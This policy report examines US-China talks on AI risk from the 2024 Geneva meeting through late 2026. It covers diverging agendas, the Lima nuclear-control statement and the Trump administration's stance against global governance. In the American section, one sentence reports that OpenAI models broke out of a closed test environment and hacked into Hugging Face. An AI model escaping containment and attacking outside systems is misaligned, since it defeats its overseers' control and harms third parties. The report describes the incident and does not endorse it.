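# How US and Chinese views of AI risk, global governance and domestic goals shape what each expects from their AI talks

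## The first official talks and the problem they revealed

The United States and China held their first official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two countries lead the world in developing AI, and each sees the other as its main rival in the field. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds, and China calls this an attempt to hold back its development. Officials and experts in both countries nevertheless fear that criminals or terrorists could use AI to break into computer networks or to help make biological weapons, and that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack.

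After the Geneva talks, the United States and China went more than two years without another official meeting on AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to a standing dialogue and a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They disagree about which dangers matter most, who should write international rules and what AI is for at home, and much of that disagreement was already visible in Geneva.

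### From Woodside to Geneva

The Geneva meeting came out of a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, where Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to set up government talks on AI, as Xinhua reported in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety.

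The next day, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, compared the two governments' accounts in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023). He described the Chinese account as vaguer. It listed AI with counternarcotics and other fields where the governments should cooperate, with no particular stress on risk. Sheehan also warned that Washington would have to watch which part of the Chinese state took part, because the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Science and Technology had different concerns and abilities. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the country's AI regulations and had been lead author of Xi's proposal for global AI governance, while the ministry had led the delegation to the British AI safety summit that month.

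Six months later both governments announced the Geneva meeting, but they described different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), dated 13 May, gave one subject, how each government understood and dealt with the risks of advanced AI systems. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry said both sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern", which could include the chip restrictions.

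The gap was narrower than the two announcements suggest. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) reports that American officials told journalists before the meeting that they too would discuss the role of international governance. But they wanted no joint statement or "deliverables" (concrete results), and they ruled out any joint research on the most advanced systems. One official said of chips and related controls that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation".

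### Who sat on each side

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American team. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Breaking Defense described them as mid-tier officials and noted that Center did not hold ambassador's rank. Staff from the Department of Commerce, which administers the chip controls, came with them.

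Yang Tao, director-general of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation, according to the Chinese account translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Five other bodies sent representatives: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Sheehan had named two bodies as likely to lead the delegation, but neither did.

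A government's choice of delegation leader is a clue to what it thinks a meeting is for. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, so the choice of Yang suggests that Beijing treated AI as one issue in that relationship, to be discussed alongside the grievances between the two countries. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, which fits the American wish for a specialist discussion of risk.

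American analysts have since mainly used this contrast to explain why Geneva went badly. Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington sent technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) called this a mismatch and blamed it for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which let the two sides arrive with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

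These accounts somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The Chinese team included the ministries that regulate AI and run science policy, and the two Americans who led the US side were policy officials, not laboratory scientists. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Geneva as a meeting on military uses of AI, but neither government's text supports this, and neither list of participants includes a defence ministry. All three accounts come from Washington think tanks, and none names a participant as a source. The difference in who led the two teams is on record, but the analysts are inferring how far it shaped the conversation. The two governments' own reports of the meeting are consistent with that inference.

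### Two accounts of one day

A readout is a government's published account of a meeting. It is usually short, and officials choose every phrase, writing for audiences at home and in third countries as well as for the other side. It is therefore good evidence of what a government wanted people to know, but weaker evidence of what happened in the meeting. The White House issued the American readout of the Geneva talks on 15 May as a second *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese readout appeared on a foreign ministry social media account, and the government's English website carried a version of it as CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

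| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| What the two sides discussed | Their approaches to AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI, ways to govern it, and ways to use it for economic and social development |
| Complaint about the other side | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US "restrictions and repression" against China in AI |
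| International rules | A global consensus that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations (UN) as "main channel" |
| What should follow | Open lines of communication on AI risk, as part of managing competition | Action on what the two presidents had agreed in San Francisco |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The American complaint is hard to interpret because, as PBS pointed out at the time, Watson did not say what kind of misuse she meant. The Chinese complaint is clearer because Beijing had already protested against the chip controls many times.

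The American and Chinese accounts overlap in saying that AI brings benefits as well as risks. The American text also has a sentence on sustainable development "for developing and developed countries alike", a theme more often associated with Chinese diplomacy. Single words in the Chinese account can't support strong conclusions, because its English versions differ. CGTN has China stating its "solemn position" on US restrictions, while the Geopolitechs translation has a "stern stance", and the UN's "main channel" in the first becomes a "leading role" in the second.

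The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, and both governments said they were satisfied, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The lack of a second round is better evidence that the talks failed than the lack of a joint statement, which the Americans had said in advance they did not want. The two governments' accounts of plans for a second round also differ. In late August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, held two days of talks with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. The two sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party*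 (2024) lists AI safety and risk among the topics but does not mention another round.

The two governments held no further official AI talks under Biden. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in September 2026 that the Geneva talks were still the last official AI dialogue (Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, or "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety").

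### Agenda, forum and outcome

Hass complains of mismatched expectations. In this report, a government's expectations of a dialogue are its views on three things: which subjects the talks should cover (the agenda), which setting and people are right for them (the forum), and what they should produce (the outcome). Two governments can agree on one of these and disagree on another, and a disagreement over agenda needs a different remedy from one over outcome.

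The two countries' agendas in Geneva overlapped on the risks of AI but differed on technology restrictions. China may have raised the restrictions only to protest them, which would have left room to discuss other subjects. If it expected to trade cooperation on safety for chips, the American refusal to negotiate left little to discuss. Singer thinks China wanted this trade. However, the Chinese readout records only a protest, and Sullivan said later that year that Chinese officials "at all levels" raised the restrictions in public and in private, which makes the complaint sound more routine. The published texts do not settle which China intended.

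Both governments accepted the Geneva talks, but neither regarded them as the main place for making rules. China used the two-country meeting to say that global rules should be made at the UN. American officials ranked the meeting below their work with allies. They told reporters that it was "fundamentally different" from their collaboration with "like-minded partners", and that the United States was competing with China to shape the rules while exploring whether all countries could accept some of them.

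Forum also covers how official a conversation is. Diplomats number the levels:

- Track 1 is a formal meeting between diplomats and other officials, who speak for their governments. Geneva was track 1.
- Track 2 brings together people outside government, such as scholars, company staff and retired officials. They can speak more openly because they commit nobody.
- Track 1.5 lies between the two, with serving officials and private experts in the same room.

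Track 2 meetings on AI began before the official talks and have been more regular. By mid-2026, Brookings and Tsinghua University had run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. A different group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in the same month as the Geneva talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who took part, told DefenseScoop (2024) that the whole point was for the two countries to speak candidly when they might not be able to do so officially. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024) records a further dialogue held by video that August, with Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, on the Chinese side and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, on the American side.

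In the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings group, gave two reasons for holding track 2 meetings. Governments can disown whatever comes out of them, and serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. This deniability also limits track 2, because governments have not agreed to the ideas it produces.

Whether the Geneva talks failed depends on what each side wanted from them. The Americans wanted an exchange of views and got one. China wanted a broadly accepted global framework and action on what the presidents had agreed, which one day of mid-level talks was unlikely to achieve. Some former officials expected even less than the Americans had asked for. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing, argued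 that talking is worthwhile because it lets Washington see what China is doing with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities. That argument would give Chinese officials a reason to send diplomats rather than engineers. Edelman, by contrast, said that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake.

Sheehan had advised in 2023 that the two governments should aim first for mutual awareness and an exchange of good practice. Sheehan reasoned that each country would control its AI developers through its own regulations, so understanding the other's regulations was more useful at that stage than a binding agreement. By that standard, Geneva was a reasonable first meeting, but no second one followed.

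### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi took a common public position on one narrow point when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same words, but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

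The two governments issued no joint document, but each put a matching sentence into its own readout. The surrounding text differed. In the American readout, the presidents also affirmed the need to address AI risks and to develop military AI prudently. The first Chinese readout included neither point. A few hours later, the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both. An omission from a readout can therefore reflect editing rather than disagreement, which is a reason to read the Geneva texts cautiously too.

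The two governments managed this agreement but little else. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each already held the policy for its own reasons, so neither side's restraint depended on the other's and they only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. This fits the record on the American side, where the Biden administration had written its own prohibition into a national security memorandum the month before, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted.

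The statement also required little of either country. It called for no inspections or exchange of technical secrets, and it did not cover chips. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. On that view, the statement was valuable largely because the two countries had agreed on it. For once, they expected the same agenda, forum and outcome: a single decision, agreed between the two presidents and expressed in one line of text.

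If China already held this policy, its earlier conduct is puzzling. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that only weeks before, China had declined to join a text from an international meeting in Seoul ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and GZERO Media wrote of months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. Asked what had changed, Sullivan said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Neither government has explained the apparent shift. Beijing may have objected to the Seoul forum or to other parts of the text rather than to the principle. It may also have wanted a visible result from Xi's last meeting with Biden.

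Geneva's contribution is similarly unclear. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the Lima agreement, and the White House presented the Lima language as building on it. But neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons, and American officials had declined beforehand to say whether the subject would come up. The talks may have helped make the Lima agreement possible, but no published text traces the Lima sentence back to them.

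The wording also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not software that detects a missile launch, sorts the warnings or advises the person who decides. According to a summary by aisafetychina, Tsinghua University scholar Sun Chenghao considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems unrealistic. Sun wants the two countries to add detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risk, and to bring in the other nuclear powers.

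Biden and Xi made no progress in Lima on their larger dispute over export controls. Xi objected to the controls, Biden defended them, and Sullivan said that neither position was a surprise. The two leaders were able to agree on the nuclear sentence at the same meeting because it did not depend on that dispute, whereas a broader agreement on AI would have had to address or avoid it.

There was little time to build on the sentence, and Sullivan conceded that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance of keeping it. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. No official round took place in 2025. When the two presidents revived the idea of talks in May 2026, Hass advised settling the agenda and the expected results before the talks began.

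### Chronology

- 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, and agree to hold government talks on AI.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI for sustainable development by consensus, after what a US official described to Breaking Defense as very hard negotiation with China over the text.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first talks on AI, in Geneva.
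- 27–28 August 2024: Sullivan and Wang meet near Beijing; China reports agreement on a second round of AI talks, with no date.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 20 January 2025: Trump succeeds Biden.
- 26 July 2025: Shanghai hosts an international meeting on AI governance, where Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu promotes Xi's 2023 proposals, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025).
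- 25 September 2025: The UN launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York. Ma calls there for equal participation by all countries, as reported in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).
- 7 April 2026: The US company Anthropic announces that its model Claude Mythos has found unknown software flaws and that it will not release the model publicly; MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting the talks.
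- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing and agrees with Xi on a government dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirms on 19 May in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- 6–7 July 2026: The UN dialogue holds its first session in Geneva, the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
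- September 2026: The United States and China agree to a standing dialogue on AI and a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents.

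## The American position: keep the lead, manage specific dangers, accept no global regulator

The Trump administration spent more than a year telling other governments that they worried too much about AI before it agreed in May 2026 to restart the AI talks. Its officials believe that the United States leads the world in AI, that Americans and their allies are safer while that lead lasts, and that heavy regulation would give the lead to China. They accept that AI creates some serious dangers and will discuss those with Beijing, but they will not let an international body regulate AI.

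Trump summarized this position in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him telling delegates that whoever wins AI "wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". He also promised not to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

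In the same speech, Trump renamed AI because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans, but Trump's officials now use it for AI in general, so their "superintelligence dialogue" with China refers to the AI dialogue.

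### Why officials treat the lead as a safety measure

*America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's main strategy, published in July 2025, makes the clearest argument that an American lead protects people. It predicts that dangerous abilities will appear first in the most advanced models, which are American. By testing those models, the government can therefore see what foreign adversaries will have later and get some time to prepare. A country in second place might discover the same abilities only when someone used them against it.

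Officials also argue that the lead gives them bargaining power. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". He added that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

The administration's third argument is that if much of the world is going to depend on another country's AI, that AI should be American. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed countries that will buy much of their AI from abroad in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he promised supply chains that "minimize backdoor risk" and models "without embedded political orthodoxies". He did not name China,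 but he was clearly contrasting American AI with Chinese AI.

Anyone who accepts these arguments will see a rule that slows American companies as a danger in itself. Trump claimed in September 2026 that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

The case for keeping the lead is strongest for threats from hostile governments and criminals, who would gain from having better AI than their targets, and weaker for accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, as Roytburg recounted in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). America's lead over China did not prevent this. A race could make such accidents more likely if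 companies cut testing short to stay ahead.

The size of the lead also determines how much warning the preview gives. Trump calls the lead large, but ABC News describes major advances by Chinese models despite US-led restrictions that deny China the best chips. American companies have started to use these models. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, to counter China.

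The American lead gives Washington bargaining leverage only if Washington will trade something for Chinese concessions, and the administration has not offered to slow American development. It may instead be counting on Beijing to talk to whoever knows most about the dangers.

### The dangers at the top of the list

Cyberattacks get the most attention. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The order requires agencies to prioritize defending national security, military and civilian government computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

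The order also asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable models of their time, before releasing them. Cameron (2026) described this as a sharp change of course in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. But companies can decline, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

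The White House hesitated before signing even this order. In late May it abruptly postponed a nearly identical one after inviting AI executives to the signing, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The administration completed the preview arrangements in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Trump still opened the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by crediting American leadership to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order is best read as a limited exception to that stance for models that could threaten national security.

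*America's AI Action Plan* lists biological and chemical weapons alongside cyberattack as risks, and warns that AI could open new routes for people who want to make dangerous pathogens. It proposes that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and that federal experts test frontier models for weapons-related abilities. Bessent raised a similar danger in Beijing, where he spoke of a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from what Lawder called "non-state bad actors". The United States and China can discuss this danger fairly easily, since both would be targets.

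US officials also see China itself as a major danger. The Action Plan proposed checking Chinese models for censorship and for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points" (quoted in ABS-CBN, *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance*). US officials also accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. Above all, they fear that China will pull ahead. In June 2026, Bessent called that America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

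Taken literally, Bessent's remarks mean that he considers losing to China a greater danger than any the technology poses. He was speaking to American audiences, and the September warning came shortly before Xi visited Washington, so some of what he said was probably positioning. But his remarks match what Trump told the UN.

Trump has dismissed warnings about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. He told the UN that the people predicting death by AI were "the very same people" who had predicted death by global warming. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, pointed out that Trump's account of climate change was false. Earlier that month Trump had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a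 "high IQ", as Roytburg noted.

Kratsios made the argument more carefully in New Delhi, where he objected to building AI policy around "safety and speculative risks" because he thinks it protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also said that governments that centralise control of AI in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use it for "tyrannical control", a danger that safety advocates mention less often. He compared the likely result of safety-focused policy to the history of nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades.

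Other official statements leave more room for concern about control. The Action Plan admits that developers poorly understand how frontier models work inside, and it proposes research on controlling them. Trump told the UN that "we have to be careful" and that the Department of Justice would "rein things in" if necessary. In a speech on 10 November 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". An official can support that aim without believing that AI might one day escape human control, and that support may be enough for the talks.

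### Growth, light regulation, exports and military power

The administration expects AI to bring prosperity at home and influence abroad. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. He also said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States.

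Trump's order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws was meant to protect that growth. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that fifty sets of state rules would slow its companies, especially start-ups. He singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination because he thought it might force models to give false answers.

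A president cannot repeal state laws, so Trump put pressure on the states by other means:

- He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and to deny the states that have them part of their remaining federal broadband money.
- He told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would replace conflicting state rules with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

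The White House is fighting US states over AI rules, so it is unlikely to accept rules from a foreign government or the UN. The December order still allows for some federal regulation. In it, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for what companies must report about their models, which would override conflicting state requirements.

The second aim is to export American AI. In July 2025 Trump created a programme to sell "full-stack" packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Its stated purpose, in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from "our adversaries". Kratsios added to the programme in New Delhi, announcing new financing from American development agencies and a World Bank fund, help for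 foreign companies that want to build on American technology, and a branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers to countries buying American AI. China offers many of the same governments its own technology and training.

The administration also wants AI to strengthen the armed forces. The Action Plan calls for the military to adopt AI rapidly so that the United States keeps its global advantage. This helps explain why American officials resist any general limit on development. A limit on the most capable models would also limit a military resource, and neither country could easily verify that the other was complying.

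Light regulation leaves the president considerable power over individual companies. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump named him in a social media post and wrote of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Roytburg. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Yet on 29 September AI executives reached an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

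Public opinion is at odds with this approach. Kratsios named lack of trust and uncertainty about regulation as the two main obstacles to wider use of AI in the United States. In the December 2025 order, Trump promised that the proposed federal law would leave alone state rules on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) and on how states buy and use AI. Child safety and data centres easily rouse local voters, so he had good political reasons for those exceptions.

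The order mentioned protecting children, copyrights and communities, and preventing censorship. Two months later, Kratsios gave much the same list but added workers and families. That addition is weak evidence of a change in policy, and neither the order nor the speech contains a plan for people who lose their jobs to AI.

The administration's position on international rules did not soften after the midterm elections of November 2026, which The Straits Times called a "humbling" for Trump. On 19 November Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A Congress less friendly to Trump could still make it harder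 to pass the national law he wants.

### No regulator above national governments

"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi, noting that the administration had said so many times. He argued that rules for AI should serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people", so each country should make its own. He thought international efforts were either purely symbolic or took away countries' self-determination. He complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

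Trump used harsher words at the UN, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A few days later, after the White House announced the new dialogue with China, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

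The distinction makes sense if "governance" means a body with authority over its members. Two governments that warn each other about accidents remain free to act as they choose and can stop the warnings at any time. An international regulator could tell American companies what to build, and China would have a say in its decisions. The Action Plan raises a similar concern under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

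"Drift" is a vaguer worry. Practices developed in a two-country dialogue, such as a shared definition of a serious incident or a common test for dangerous models, could spread to other countries and become an international standard. Kratsios did not say how much of that he would accept.

The administration objects much more to rules written by an international body than to rules that spread with American products. Trump's export order calls for countries everywhere to adopt American "governance models" along with American technology, and the Action Plan seeks the same for American standards. Kratsios would answer that buyers choose American AI freely, and he told an audience in New Delhi that the United States was not "imposing global standards". But a country that builds its public services on American systems may find that choice hard to reverse.

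### What Washington expects from the talks

These beliefs lead to modest expectations, which Bessent described on 10 November in New York, a week before he was due to travel with Trump to Shenzhen. Newsroom America's summary of the Treasury's text, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), reports that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

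The agenda covers dangers that a rival can help manage without much harm to the American lead. A warning that a model has escaped its test environment may be embarrassing to give, but it need not include how to build the model. It could also stop the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Cooperation on testing is more sensitive because a good test for biological weapons skills contains information about biological weapons, and American officials already accuse China of extracting capabilities from American models. They will probably share general methods and withhold detailed results.

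Domestic policy limits what American negotiators can promise about testing. American companies show their models to the government voluntarily, so Washington can tell Beijing how it tests models but can't guarantee that every company will wait for the test before releasing one. A more ambitious agreement would need a US law that the administration does not want.

Bessent applied the idea of human command to AI as a whole, while the Lima statement applied it only to nuclear weapons. His broader promise is also vaguer, and officials would have to decide what it requires in cases such as an AI agent that runs software for hours without supervision.

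The administration wants bilateral talks directed by the two presidents. Technology officials led the American side in Geneva, but it was Bessent, who is responsible for much of the economic relationship with China, who presented the AI dialogue alongside new US-China boards for trade and investment. He also discussed the incident channel with Chinese officials before the September summit. His role brings the American approach a little closer to China's practice of treating AI as one part of the overall relationship. This could help the AI talks survive, because both presidents have put effort into that relationship, but it could also expose the talks to every dispute over tariffs.

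Washington wants information and a working channel, without any limit on what American companies may develop. In September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. Bessent, however, said that "the need to engage in new areas of risk management" will grow as AI advances. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

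### Americans who want the talks to do more

Some of the strongest pressure for a broader agenda comes from employees of the companies that the administration says it is protecting. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Signers would presumably want the talks with China to include engineers, who would work out how both countries could slow down and how each could check that the other had.

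Roytburg reported that in an essay of 12 September, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to open themselves fully to independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk supported the call, while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the fears were overblown. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected global control of AI. Amodei and Altman were due to brief the Security Council on AI and international security the next day.

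Amodei wants the United States to hold back Chinese progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips, but he wrote in the same essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News reported. He may think the restrictions make a slowdown safe for the United States, since a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing it. Chinese officials have little reason to accept a plan in which the United States secures its lead before slowing down, and China's foreign ministry criticised the essay within days.

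In November Amodei turned the appeal into proposals for American law in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would let American negotiators promise another government that the US will block risky training runs, because the US government would have the power to do so. Amodei would want a dialogue to get both countries to accept comparable delays, with some means of checking.

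Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves, usually by making life hard for smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Kratsios had made the same point about established companies in February. But the plan could suit Anthropic and still reduce the danger. Sacks was also talking about American law, so his remark is only a hint of what he would accept from talks with Beijing. He would presumably oppose any commitment abroad that brought such rules in at home.

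Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, would settle for less than Amodei. She told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that Trump and Xi needed only to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". Her standard is close to what Bessent describes, but Trump calls the most serious of those risks a hoax, which makes even that acknowledgement harder.

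### Americans who want the talks to do less

Many in Congress see AI mainly as a contest. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" in the struggle for AI leadership. Mast and Senator Jim Banks both feared that China was eroding the American lead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by Banks's office.

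Someone who sees China this way might object that the talks are useless, because Beijing will report only the incidents it cannot hide and will use the meetings to complain about chips, as it did in Geneva. They might also object that the talks are harmful, because they could teach Chinese officials how Americans find weaknesses in models and give Washington a reason to delay new restrictions to keep a summit friendly. Bessent's remark that China agreed to talk because it was behind supports the worry about teaching Chinese officials, since the country that is behind has more to learn.

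The first objection is harder to answer. Neither government can force the other to admit an accident, and if no warnings come through the channel during a crisis, each side could be falsely reassured. The second objection depends on what American officials share in the meetings. They can warn about a runaway model, or ask whether a cyberattack was deliberate, without explaining how they test anything. Jeannette Chu, the former export control officer, also argued against staying away, because the talks are a way to find out what China is doing.

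Sceptics of this kind would prefer no dialogue, or a channel only for emergencies. They would drop the exchange on testing first and keep chip restrictions out of the talks. Many of them could agree with Amodei on chip restrictions, but they disagree with him about what the United States should do with the time its lead provides.

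## The Chinese position: development and security together, equal standing, a role for the UN

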